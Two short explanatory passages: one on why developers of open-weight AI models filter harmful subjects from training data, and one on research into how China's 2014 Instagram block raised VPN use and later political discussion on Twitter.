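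Developers can't fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so they have to build in protection beforehand, for example by leaving harmful subjects out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering the data this way resists misuse better than other methods, but calls the protections for open-weight models immature overall.

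China's renewal of its firewall has the longest follow-up. In the months after the Instagram block, VPN companies reported disruptions and users complained that their tools kept failing. Hobbs and Roberts can't say whether the government was reacting to the new VPN users, or how many of those users gave up.

However, they then looked at who discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo on Chinese-language Twitter in July 2017. About three times as many of these people had joined in the week after the block as in an average week before it. Since the block had raised sign-ups about sixfold, each person who joined that week was perhaps half as likely to take part in the discussion as someone who joined in an average week. But so many people had joined that the audience for forbidden politics was still larger because of the block nearly three years later.
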